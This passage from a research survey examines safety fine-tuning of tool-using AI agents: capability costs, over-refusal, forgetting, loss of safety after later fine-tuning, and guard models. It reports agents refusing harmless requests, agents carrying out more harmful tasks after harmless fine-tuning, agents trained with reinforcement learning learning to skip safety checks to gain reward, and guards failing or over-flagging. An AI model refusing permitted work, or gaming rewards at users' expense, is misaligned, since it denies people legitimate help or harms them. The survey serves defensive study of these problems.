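The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests whether a model calls the right function with the right arguments. Xie and colleagues compared models trained only on their ordinary examples with models also trained on ToolSafety.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL, overall | 44.5% → 43.7% | 44.4% → 43.6% |
| BFCL, conversations of several turns | 9.0% → 11.5% | 9.0% → 8.8% |
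| BFCL, making no call when no tool fits | 84.0% → 80.3% | 79.1% → 73.7% |
| AgentHarm, score on harmless tasks | about 47% → 46% | about 46% → 45% |

Adding ToolSafety lowered overall scores by under 1 point on BFCL and about 1 point on AgentHarm. Adding ToolAlign instead lowered Llama's scores more, to 40.3% on BFCL and about 34% on AgentHarm. The clearest loss from ToolSafety was that both models more often called a tool when none was suitable, an error that a test of refusals would miss.

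The "before" models had already received ordinary tool training, so the table isolates the effect of the safety examples. It does not show how the rest of the training affected the original chat models. That training can greatly reduce capability. In *AgentDoG 1.5*, ordinary training alone cut AgentDojo utility by more than half. The table's scores on longer conversations also started at 9%, so they could not have fallen much.

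### Why the ratio is only part of the lesson

Xie and colleagues looked for a good data mix by training Llama 3.1 8B on 20,000 ordinary examples and between 100 and 10,000 safety examples. The score on harmless tasks held steady up to about 1,000 safety examples and then fell. Over-refusal was already high at 1,000, so they made both parts of the mix ten times larger.

| Ordinary examples | Safety examples | Harmless requests refused | Harm score |
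|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 14.77% (26 of 176) | 8.61% |
| 200,000 | 10,000 | 2.27% (4 of 176) | 5.01% |

The harm score reflects how much of AgentHarm's harmful tasks the agent completed. The larger mix improved both measures, so in this comparison the developers did not have to worsen one to improve the other.

Both mixes contain 20 ordinary examples for each safety example, so the ratio cannot explain the difference. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model trained on too few ordinary examples doesn't fully learn how to use its tools and refuses by mistake. If the examples were spread evenly over 10,000 tools, the smaller mix would contain two ordinary uses of each tool and the larger one twenty. An agent trained on only two ordinary uses of a mail tool could easily learn to refuse tasks that involve mail tools.

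The researchers recommend a ratio of "20:1 or lower". A developer with 2,000 ordinary examples and 100 safety examples would meet it and could still get an agent that refuses too much, because the ordinary data also needs to be large and varied, whatever the ratio. The wording is also ambiguous, since a lower ratio of ordinary to safety data would mean proportionally more safety data. Their main models used about 14:1.

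The experiment doesn't prove that ordinary data alone made the difference. The larger mix also had more safety examples and, with the same number of passes over the data, ten times as much training. Two more runs would help separate these causes: one with 200,000 ordinary and 1,000 safety examples, and one that trains on the smaller mix for ten times as long.

### AutoSafe's rise in utility

Zhou and colleagues report that safety training made their agents much more useful. People read the complete trajectories for about 50 tasks per test set and judged whether the agent had met the user's requirements. AutoSafe itself generated one of the test sets, SEDA.

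| Model | Utility on ToolEmu | Utility on SEDA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.0% → 91.8% | 30.0% → 74.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.0% → 98.0% | 87.7% → 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.0% → 76.0% | 38.0% → 72.0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 52.0% → 80.0% | 40.0% → 72.0% |

Sampling error can't explain gains this large, but other factors could. The untrained small models failed more than half of the tasks on average, so they had plenty of room to improve. Every agent had to write a thought, an action and the action's input in a fixed layout, and end with the action "Final Answer". Five passes over about 600 examples in that layout could teach a small model to follow it. The 70-billion-parameter model, which started out much better, gained less.

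The test tasks also resemble the training tasks, since a similar pipeline prepared both with the same kinds of tools and simulated outputs. Training on these tasks should improve test performance, regardless of what the model learns about safety.

The pipeline writes a list of "expected achievements" for evaluating each task, and these often require caution. In one task, the user wants to delete three notes named "financialReport", but more than three notes match. The expected achievement is to ask the user which ones to delete, so an agent that deletes the first three fails on both safety and utility. Counting caution as part of usefulness is sensible, but it means the utility score partly measures safety. Inconsistent grading is a smaller worry, because the people who graded utility agreed fairly well with each other (a kappa of 0.725).

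Zhou and colleagues wanted to rule out agents that are safe because they do nothing, and their results do so. The study did not test mathematics, coding or a standard set of function calls, so it doesn't show that safety training leaves other skills intact.

### A large loss on longer tool tasks

Sun and colleagues found a much larger drop in capability when they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on AgentAlign's data. The model's score on BFCL's multi-turn tasks fell from 64% to 17%. On API-Bank, which checks calls to 48 services such as banking and scheduling, it fell from 86% to 65%.

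The BFCL part has 200 tasks, so the agent went from solving about 128 to about 34. Each task takes several actions, and the agent passes only if it leaves the simulated environment in the correct final state, so one wrong argument can make it fail the whole task. If a task needs eight correct calls and errors are independent, lowering the accuracy of each call from 95% to 80% lowers the success rate from 66% to 17%.

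AgentAlign's training data include working tool calls for harmless requests, but including these examples did not prevent the loss of capability. The examples resemble AgentHarm's harmless tasks more than BFCL's long ones, so a developer who tested only on AgentHarm could have missed the loss. The ToolSafety models scored 9% on multi-turn tasks before safety training, so they had almost no multi-turn ability to lose. Today's strongest agents have far more, so the small losses measured on weak models are little evidence of how much stronger agents would lose.

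### Conflict, forgetting and drift

Safety examples can conflict with ordinary ones. Suppose 100 ordinary examples show an agent e-mailing files as asked, and 100 safety examples show it refusing requests that look the same to the model. The training loss is then lowest when the model refuses half of such requests. Making both sets ten times larger would not help, because the examples would still be evenly split.

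Over-refusal in the ToolSafety experiment fell when both sets grew. Most refusals with the smaller mix therefore probably happened because the model had not yet seen enough data to learn to tell harmless requests from harmful ones.

Safety fine-tuning can make a model forget skills that don't conflict with safety. The same parameters support many skills, so an update that makes refusals more likely can also cause errors in calculations. If the training set contains no calculations, the loss doesn't penalize those errors. Researchers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting.

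Drift is the distance between the original model's answers and the tuned model's answers. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(*y*|*x*) log[π₀(*y*|*x*)/π(*y*|*x*)]

where π₀ is the original model, π is the tuned one and the sum runs over possible answers *y*. It is zero when the two give every answer the same probability. Some drift is the purpose of safety training. If a model refused 1% of harmful requests before training and 99% afterwards, the KL divergence for the choice between refusing and complying would be about 4.5 on those requests. On a request to tidy a folder, it should stay near zero.

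### What the theory proves

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, analysed conflict mathematically. They were concerned with the reverse problem, in which a developer adds a new skill to a safe model and wants it to stay safe. But their formula describes any training on a mix of ordinary and safety data. The parameters θ minimize

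average ordinary loss + λ · average safety loss

where λ is the weight on the safety data. With 20 ordinary examples for every safety example, λ is 0.05.

Let the capability gap be the amount by which the trained model's loss on ordinary data exceeds the lowest possible loss. Chen and colleagues prove that

capability gap ≤ λ Σ *s*(*x*) · KL(*q*ₛ(*x*)‖*q*ₒ(*x*))

The sum covers only inputs *x* that can occur in both kinds of data, called the context overlap. The factor *s*(*x*) is the share of safety examples with input *x*, and *q*ₛ and *q*ₒ are the target answers in the safety data and the ordinary data. The bound grows when the two kinds of data share more inputs and when their target answers to those inputs differ more. If they share no inputs, the capability gap is zero.

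This result depends on the strong assumptions that the model can represent the target answers and that training reaches the best possible solution. The proof compares the trained model with an ideal one that follows the ordinary data on every ordinary input and the safety data on all others. A model that can do both perfectly does not forget, so the theorem accounts for conflict between the two kinds of data but not for forgetting.

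It also treats each kind of data as a complete distribution, so the number of examples doesn't affect the bound. Both of ToolSafety's mixes have λ = 0.05 and would get the same bound if their examples came from the same sources, but the agent trained on one mix refused more than six times as many harmless requests as the agent trained on the other.

The title refers to fundamental trade-offs, but the theorem gives only an upper bound on the loss and does not prove that any loss must occur. A serious fault can also have little effect on the average. In the e-mail example, the legitimate requests make up 0.5% of the ordinary data, so refusing half of them raises the average ordinary loss by only about 0.003.

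Another theorem by Chen and colleagues bounds the loss of safety when a developer who lacks the original safety data uses a substitute. The bound shrinks when the substitute has more weight and when its inputs and answers are closer to the original's. The theorem also assumes that the model's log-probabilities are bounded. The proof does not depend on which data concern safety, so the same argument applies to ordinary data used to preserve old skills. Those data should resemble the work the agent must still be able to do, so short questions about the weather are a poor substitute for long tasks in a company's file system.

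The experiments used Llama-2-7B, with general instruction data standing in for safety data. Two substitute datasets had the same questions but answers from different models. The one with answers from GPT-4, which also wrote the original's answers, preserved the original behaviour better than the one with answers from an older model. Training on code, which shared few inputs with the protected data, left the smallest capability gap. These results support the mathematics of mixing data, but the experiments did not test refusals or tool use.

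### The safety tax on reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before answering. In *Safety Tax*, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers. They used two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs each question with a short, fixed thought and an immediate refusal, while SafeChain has longer reasoning. The table gives the results for one of the models, s1.1-32B.

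| Test | Before | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 (competition mathematics) | 40.0% | 13.3% | 30.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 58.6% | 35.4% | 51.5% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 91.6% | 48.8% | 87.4% |
| Average | 63.4% | 32.5% | 56.3% |
| Harmful answers | 60.4% | 0.8% | 30.8% |

Fine-tuning on DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered accuracy by 31 points. The model's average fell below the 40.8% of the ordinary chat model that other researchers had built it from, so it lost all the accuracy that reasoning training had added. Fine-tuning on SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7 points but removed only half of the harmful answers.

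Huang and colleagues used a harsh training recipe that updated every parameter, went through the examples five times and included no mathematics or science. DirectRefusal also contained 1,000 examples with very little reasoning before the answer, and the model may have carried that habit over to mathematics. The result is a good reason not to train a reasoning model only on short refusals, but it is weaker evidence about training on a mix that includes ordinary problems.

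Models that lose more capability don't always become safer. After fine-tuning on SafeChain, LIMO lost 8 points on GPQA, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. A version of DeepSeek's model lost only 1 point, and its rate of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suggest that SafeChain did less damage to the DeepSeek model because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, so they were closer to the way the model already reasoned.

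Later work treats the tax as something to reduce. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as an inevitable loss, and reports that the remedies tried so far still left a slight loss. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as any drop from the original model's reasoning score, which leaves open whether training must cause one. Its method uses SFT to teach the model to reason about safety, then selects moderately difficult examples and applies reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a finding that shorter reasoning in the safety examples gives a better trade-off. However, DirectRefusal had the shortest reasoning and did the most damage, so length alone can't determine the outcome.

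### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that reinforcement learning preserved old skills better than SFT. They trained Qwen2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested it on unrelated tasks, including general knowledge, instruction following and coding. They tried dozens of settings for each method to avoid comparing a gentle version of one with an aggressive version of the other. With GRPO, the reinforcement learning method they used, scores on the old tests hardly changed as the model learned the new task. SFT reached similar scores on the new task but lost much more of the old ability.

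Reinforcement learning can make an agent safe with a smaller change to the model than supervised fine-tuning (SFT), because it starts from the model's own answers. Suppose an agent that has read the planted line in notes.txt would e-mail the files with probability 0.90. Its safe alternatives are moving the note into a subfolder (0.06), asking the user (0.03) and giving a formal refusal (0.01). Rewarding all three equally and removing the unsafe action raises their probabilities to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Of all the policies that are always safe, this one is closest to the original model, with a KL divergence of KL(π‖π₀) = log(1/0.10) ≈ 2.3. An SFT dataset containing only formal refusals pulls the agent towards always refusing, which has a divergence of log(1/0.01) ≈ 4.6 because the original model would rarely have refused.

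Shenfeld and colleagues prove a version of this for simple cases with a right-or-wrong reward. In their experiments with a small image-recognition network, KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the parameters had moved explained between 34% and 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

Training on the model's own answers seems to matter more than the reinforcement learning algorithm. In the small network, SFT on labels chosen to minimize drift caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on answers from a model already trained by reinforcement learning matched that model's balance of learning and forgetting. A developer could therefore try SFT on the agent's own safe actions instead of refusals written by another model.

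More recent results complicate this account. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), which studied small models learning from stronger ones, found that training on the learner's own answers did not consistently reduce forgetting. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, determined how much the model forgot. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) reports two training runs with almost identical drift, by a different measure, but one model kept 83% of its earlier performance and the other 95%. In the same paper, the model trained with reinforcement learning forgot almost nothing but also learned little, and its score on school mathematics rose from 44.8% to 47.2%. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that SFT disrupted more of a 3-billion-parameter model's internal circuits than reinforcement learning did, but the model learned the new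 task faster with SFT.

None of these experiments trained an agent to avoid unsafe calls. They still give a developer good reason to try a lower learning rate before replacing SFT, since changing the learning rate takes much less work than building a simulator and a reward.

### Mixing in ordinary data

Ordinary training examples address both conflict and forgetting, and ToolSafety provides the most direct evidence that they help in agents. AgentAlign's result on BFCL suggests that these examples must cover long tasks as well as short requests. They should also include harmless requests that look dangerous, because an agent is most likely to refuse those by mistake.

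*On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes filling the store of old examples with the model's own outputs instead of the original reference answers. This keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour without changing the training program. A developer could save an agent's successful trajectories from before safety training and mix them with the new examples.

Rewards can serve the same purpose in reinforcement learning. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes FATE, a method that turns an agent's failures into corrected examples, then filters them by security, utility, over-refusal and trajectory validity. Scoring these criteria separately should make it harder for an agent to become safer at the expense of completing its tasks.

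### Low-rank updates and SafeLoRA

LoRA adds to each original matrix the product *BA* of two narrow matrices, *B* and *A*. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 2, the setting Zhou and colleagues used for AutoSafe, *B* and *A* together have 16,384. This restricts how the model can change, but they did not compare it with full fine-tuning, so we can't tell from their results whether the restriction helped preserve the model's capabilities.

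Fine-tuning with low-rank updates (LoRA) can still make a model forget earlier abilities. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train small models on multiple-choice and yes/no questions. Some of the models then answered open questions about harmful topics with a single letter or word. An automatic judge rated many of these meaningless answers unsafe, so the models appeared less safe because they had become less capable.

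The same study tested SafeLoRA, which is meant to keep a safe model safe during ordinary fine-tuning. It compares the parameters of a safety-trained model with those of the same model without safety training, and treats the difference as the "safe" direction of change. When a LoRA update differs too much from that direction, SafeLoRA projects the update onto it. Each cell in the next table gives accuracy on the new task, then the share of harmful answers.

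| Model and new task | LoRA | SafeLoRA, most accurate version | SafeLoRA, safest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, school mathematics | 68.5% / 6.9% | 67.8% / 3.2% | 49.7% / 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, science | 74.1% / 3.6% | 69.9% / 6.7% | 67.7% / 3.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, school mathematics | 72.8% / 8.5% | 79.1% / 6.9% | 78.1% / 6.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 77.7% / 5.7% | 75.9% / 9.7% | 67.8% / 6.6% |

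SafeLoRA usually made the Llama models safer and less accurate, but its effects on the Qwen models varied. On school mathematics, Qwen3-4B improved on both measures, while Qwen3-8B got worse on both after science training. The choice of version can matter more than the method. For Llama on school mathematics, the most accurate version halved the rate of harmful answers and lowered accuracy by less than 1 point. The safest version lowered the harmful-answer rate by less than 1 further point and accuracy by another 18 points.

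One approach to safety training aims to preserve other skills by protecting the parameters that matter most for them. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* describes RPSA, a method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. The survey of trustworthiness also reports that model merging, which combines the parameters of several versions of a model, worked best among the methods one team compared.

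### Penalties for drift

Developers can also use a KL penalty like GRPO's in SFT. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) proposes a version whose reference point moves gradually during training, so the model can change only a limited amount at each stage.

Applying the penalty mainly to ordinary requests should give a better trade-off between safety and capability, because it discourages needless refusals and lost skills there but opposes the change that the developer wants on harmful requests. The agent studies above did not test this approach.

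Fine-tuning can also protect existing behaviour by keeping the model's parameters close to their old values. Chen and colleagues prove that the loss of the protected behaviour is then at most a constant times the distance the parameters move. The constant is large if the behaviour is sensitive to small parameter changes. In their experiments, this method protected the old behaviour but limited new learning more than mixing data did.

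A developer can also avoid the loss of capability by leaving the model's weights unchanged. Sun and colleagues had agents complete a few ordinary tasks before giving them a harmful one. This raised safety on AgentHarm by 23 points on average and preserved scores on BFCL and API-Bank. The method takes extra computation in each session, and the tests used models with at most 70 billion parameters.

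Larger models may also lose less from training. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that when models learned school mathematics, their safety and helpfulness scores both fell as drift grew, but fell less in the larger models. The experiment did not test training on safe tool use. No study in this literature has yet measured how much capability the strongest current agents lose from safety fine-tuning. To find out, a developer would have to test long tool tasks, harmless requests and unrelated skills separately, before and after training.

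## Does the safety gain survive further fine-tuning?

A company that adopts a model often fine-tunes it again on its own work. A law firm might train the folder agent on thousands of records of staff filing documents, none of which contain an attack or a dangerous request. If that training weakens the agent's safety, the original developer's safety test results no longer apply to the agent the firm uses.

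In experiments, further fine-tuning caused large safety losses in agents whose only safety training was the kind developers give to chat models. In the most direct test of agents that had learned tool safety from simulated tasks, most of the gain survived, but the later training was weak.

### Harmless task training

In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three open-weight models on harmless web-navigation and coding tasks, and two proprietary models on coding only. They tested web safety on WebDojo, a set of mock websites they built with harmful tasks such as buying illegal goods, and coding safety on RedCode-Exec, a set of requests to run dangerous code. The arrows show the change from before to after fine-tuning.

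| Model and work | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks carried out | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, web | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.8% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, coding | 71.8% → 71.8% | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, coding | 50.8% → 83.9% | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

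Llama's web scores change by 20, 38 and 24 percentage points. Another table in the paper lists 76.2% and 0% for the fine-tuned Llama in the last two web columns, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the loss is large in either version.

Part of the rise in harm came from greater skill. Qwen carried out 27 more of the web safety test's 63 harmful tasks after training, although it also refused six more. Before training, it had mostly failed at harmful tasks because it could hardly use the websites. Llama carried out 24 more and refused 15 fewer, so the drop in refusals explains at most 15 of the 24. In coding, Llama's success on harmless tasks did not change while harm rose by 23 points, which is better evidence that training made it less cautious.

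The prompt for web tasks also told the agent to "try your best not to reject user's demand", which would have discouraged refusals.

### PING: choosing the agent's first words

Before fine-tuning, all of Llama's refusals on WebDojo began with "I cannot". Afterwards, the model was much more likely to open with words that start the task. When Hahm and colleagues forced each answer to begin with "I can't", the agent refused every harmful web task, but its success rate on harmless tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3%.

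Their remedy, Prefix Injection Guard (PING), searches for an opening that does less damage:

1. GPT-4o writes several candidate openings.
2. The agent answers a small set of harmless and harmful tasks with each candidate placed at the start of its answer.
3. A candidate's score is the share of harmless tasks the agent does not refuse plus the share of harmful tasks it does refuse.
4. GPT-4o receives the best candidates as examples and writes new ones. After a fixed number of rounds, the highest scorer wins.

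The text selected for Llama's web agent is a comment that commits it to helping with constructive tasks and refusing harmful ones. On average, PING raised refusals of harmful tasks by 68.3 points on the web and 44.6 in coding, and lowered success on harmless tasks by 1.8 points in both settings. With PING, Llama's web agent refused 79.4% of harmful tasks, far more than it did before fine-tuning. In coding, refusal rates with PING ranged from 30% for Qwen to 73% for GPT-4o-mini, so some agents still attempted most of the harmful tasks.

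A few words can have this much effect because the fine-tuned agents still represent harm internally. Using a probe, Hahm and colleagues found that the signal of harm was still present when averaged over a harmful request, but had vanished at the point where the answer begins. PING restored it there. *DataShield* (2026) reports a similar pattern in chat models, where fine-tuning on harmless data made the model more compliant but left its ability to recognize harm intact.

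PING targets malicious requests, and none of these tests included a prompt injection.

### Rewards that discourage checking

Reinforcement learning on harmless tasks can make an agent careless even when the reward penalizes harm. In *TAP*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on tasks with a hidden hazard, such as a customer who withdraws a request just before the agent acts on it. Checking first prevents the harm but slightly reduces the reward every time, and only about one episode in ten contains the hazard. Training with GRPO maximizes average reward, so it favours acting without checking. On CAPE-Bench, Qwen3-8B caused harm in 31.2% of hazardous episodes before training and 86.3% afterwards.

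Multiplying the penalty by four or eight did not solve the problem, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group. If one of eight attempts ends in disaster and the other seven earn equal rewards, that attempt's advantage is −2.65 however large the penalty is. In groups without a disaster, training still rewards the agent for skipping the check.

Dong and colleagues' method, TAP, gives exponentially more weight to the worst attempts. In the same group, the disaster's advantage becomes about −6.9. TAP cut Qwen3-8B's harm rate on CAPE-Bench to zero and OLMo-3-7B's to 27.9%, below its original 34.4%. On a second benchmark, SafeTask, Qwen3-8B still caused harm in 66.5% of hazardous episodes, down from 91.6% before training.

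### Retraining agents that had learned tool safety

The agents above had no earlier training on synthetic risk data. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, tested agents that did. 27 models attempted ToolEmu's 144 simulated tasks, and evaluator models scored each trajectory from 0 to 3 for safety and from 0 to 3 for helpfulness. Plaut then trained four separate models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better answer in a pair more likely relative to the worse one. These models trained first on pairs that differed in safety, then on pairs that differed in helpfulness.

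The table averages the published scores for the four models on unseen tasks, at the setting that let training change them most.

| Training | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| Safety only | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 2.13 | 1.58 |
| Both at once | 2.13 | 1.67 |

Plaut measures how much of the safety gain persists by comparing the retrained agent with one that had only helpfulness training:

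(2.24 − 1.48) / (2.39 − 1.48) ≈ 0.84

The agents kept 84% of their safety gain after further fine-tuning. The evaluator that scored each agent had not supplied its training scores, so the agents probably learned more than just what one evaluator scores highly.

The safety gain may have survived because the second stage of training taught the agents very little. Helpfulness training on its own did not make the models more helpful (2.22 before, 2.21 after), and Plaut acknowledges that this could explain the result. Customers fine-tune an agent to teach it something. In Hahm and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning raised Llama's success on web tasks by 20 points, and a change that large could erase more of the safety gain.

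The result in *AgentDoG 1.5* is less reassuring. Attacks in the ASB benchmark succeeded nearly twice as often after the agent's second training stage, even though that stage still rewarded safety. No published study appears to have taken an agent trained on data like AutoSafe's or ToolSafety's, fine-tuned it for a customer's job, and measured how much of the safety gain remained.

### Guard models after harmless training

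A company may also want to adapt a guard model, for example to its own policies. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guards on 2,000 harmless examples from Alpaca, a public set of general instructions and answers. They gave each guard 20 harmful prompts and used keywords to count refusals.

| Guard | Refusals before | After harmless training | After training with the repair |
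|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 85% | 0% | 75% |
| WildGuard | 35% | 5% | 20% |
| LlamaGuard 3 8B | 5% | 15% | 25% |

Each prompt is worth 5 points, so LlamaGuard's rise amounts to two prompts. Granite Guardian's fall from 17 refusals to none is too large to be due to chance.

To explain the collapse, Hossain and colleagues examine the vectors, or lists of numbers, that represent each prompt inside the guard. Harmful and harmless prompts normally form two clusters. The separation score, which is the distance between the clusters divided by their spread, fell from 0.68 to 0 in Granite Guardian. The researchers suggest that a specialized guard stores the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts in a few directions, which further training easily overwrites.

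The other two guards do not fit this account well. WildGuard's separation rose slightly, from 0.97 to 1.01, while its refusals fell. LlamaGuard's separation fell from 0.62 to 0.47, while its refusals rose. Granite Guardian's answers also became incoherent, so the training may have damaged the model in general and not just its judgement of harm. Testing it on ordinary questions would show whether the damage is general.

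The repair uses 80 harmful and harmless prompts to find the internal directions that best separate them, then penalizes fine-tuning that moves the guard's vectors along those directions. The penalty grows when learning the new task conflicts with keeping the separation. In a larger test on WildGuard, the attack success rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after ordinary fine-tuning but fell to 3.6% with the repair. The results do not include a score on the new task, and a penalty that stopped the guard from learning would also preserve its safety.

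The study shows that a guard can be fragile, but all three guards it tested were built for chat content. It did not test guards trained on tool-use data, such as TS-Guard or StepGuard, and no published study seems to have retrained one of those for a new customer. Alpaca is also an odd choice for adapting a guard, since a company would normally use labelled safe and unsafe cases. Keyword scoring is a poor fit too, because LlamaGuard is designed to answer "safe" or "unsafe". That may be why 90% of its answers counted as neither refusal nor compliance even before fine-tuning.

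A company can avoid the risk by leaving the guard's weights unchanged. *LiSA* (2026) proposes keeping the guard fixed and turning occasional user reports of its mistakes into reusable guidance.

### Safety last, or safety throughout?

The evidence is mixed on whether safety training should come last. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which safety suffered more when task training came after safety training than in the reverse order. In Plaut's results the order made little difference, as the two sequences ended within 0.11 points of each other on safety and 0.04 on helpfulness. Finishing with safety training cut helpfulness from 2.21 to 1.58, so a developer who chooses that order needs to retest the task as well. Customers often can't choose the order, because the model they buy has already had its safety training.

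Customers can still mix safety examples into their own data. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained two chat models on three tasks in succession, adding 500 safety examples to the 5,000 task examples at each stage, and compared two ways of using the safety examples. Training Mistral 7B on supplied safe answers left its attack success rate 51.1 points below the original model's, but its refusal rate on harmless requests that sound dangerous was 53.4 points higher. Training it to match the original model's output probabilities changed the two rates by only 5.4 and 5.1 points. Scores on the new tasks stayed similar, so a customer who tested only those tasks would have missed the extra refusals.

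Matching the original model preserves its faults along with its good behaviour, so it is the better choice if that model was already safe enough. It also works without the developer's safety data, which companies rarely release. In *GR-SAP* (2026), the model itself generates examples to replace this data before the new training begins.

*SafeSearch* (2025) offers some evidence that joint training works for agents. It rewarded search agents for safe queries as well as useful answers. They produced over 90% fewer harmful outputs than an agent trained only for usefulness, and were about as accurate. Those agents had 3 or 7 billion parameters and only searched for information. An agent that edits files or sends e-mail would need a wider range of safety examples.

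Mixing safety tasks into later training does not remove the need to test after every update. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 501-billion-parameter model whose developers kept safety tasks at 5% of the reinforcement-learning mix. Refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in one stage and fell by 4.4% in the next, while compliance with harmless requests fell by 10.5% and then rose by 9.9%. Testing after only one of these stages would have given a misleading picture of the finished model.

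A test with 20 prompts is enough to reveal a collapse like Granite Guardian's. Reliably detecting a smaller drop, such as a fall in the refusal rate from 90% to 85%, takes about 700 prompts for each version of the model, if the two sets of results are independent.

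## Is a small fine-tuned guard better than a prompted general model?

Instead of training a guard, a company can prompt a strong general model to judge each tool call. This needs no synthetic data, and the company can change its policy by editing the prompt. In a 2025 comparison, a fine-tuned guard beat every prompted model by about 30 points, but the two approaches were roughly equal in an August 2026 comparison with newer general models.

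### GPT-5 and the flag-everything baseline

Huang and colleagues ran twelve general models on Pre-Exec Bench, where Safiron judged 94.9% of plans correctly. GPT-5 flagged 99.0% of the risky plans, but only 42.5% of its verdicts were correct. The benchmark has 671 risky plans and 1,001 harmless ones, so a program that flagged every plan without reading it would score

671 / (671 + 1,001) = 40.1%

A program that passed every plan would score 59.9%. GPT-5 classified about 711 plans correctly, and 664 of those were risky, so it must have passed only about 47 of the 1,001 harmless ones. The false-positive rates in the table come from the same calculation.

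| Judge | Accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every plan | 40.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Pass every plan | 59.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 40.9% | 99.9% | about 99% |
| GPT-5 | 42.5% | 99.0% | about 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.8% | 97.8% | about 92% |
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 82.2% | about 54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3% | 79.3% | about 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65.2% | 60.2% | about 31% |
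| Safiron | 94.9% | 97.3% | about 7% |

Only five of the twelve general models beat the program that passes every plan. Recall minus the false-positive rate measures how well a judge separates unsafe plans from safe ones, with random guessing scoring zero. This difference is about 4 points for GPT-5, 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 90 for Safiron.

Mixtral's result is a good argument for synthetic data because it shows that a model can write useful training data for a task it performs badly itself. Mixtral wrote the plans that trained Safiron, but flagged almost everything when used as a judge. Safiron could still learn from them because each label came from the pipeline's instruction to add a risk, not from Mixtral's classification of the finished plan.

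### Would a better prompt close the gap?

GPT-5 scored 18 points lower than GPT-4o, a weaker model, probably because it applied a broader definition of risk. A plan that e-mails a customer list to a colleague carries some risk even if the user asked for it, but the benchmark labels a plan risky only if someone has injected a risk into it. Safiron learned the benchmark's definition from thousands of labelled plans, while a prompted model has to infer it from its instructions.

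A clearer definition should also help models name risks. GPT-5 named the right type for 35.5% of the risky plans it caught, and Safiron did so for 64.6% of those it caught. Both caught nearly all of the risky plans, so excessive flagging does not explain this difference. Categories such as privacy violation and financial loss can overlap, and Safiron was trained on examples of how the benchmark's designers tend to separate them.

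Results from Claude Code's guard suggest that instructions can greatly change a judge's error rates. According to Anthropic, the guard's quick first stage and slower second stage receive the same prompt except for the final instruction, yet the second stage removed most of the false alarms. Part of that improvement came from a more permissive threshold, since the guard also missed more of the dangerous calls.

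Prompting also has limits. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the guard had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented to the action. If a user asked the agent to clean up a pull request, the guard might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the prompt but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

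Nobody appears to have tested whether GPT-5 can pick out the riskier plan when shown the harmless and risky versions from Pre-Exec Bench side by side. If it usually chose correctly, its low score on the benchmark would mainly reflect a badly placed threshold, which a better prompt or a few labelled examples could move. If it often chose wrongly, that would suggest fine-tuning adds an ability that prompting could not.

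### A near tie with newer general models

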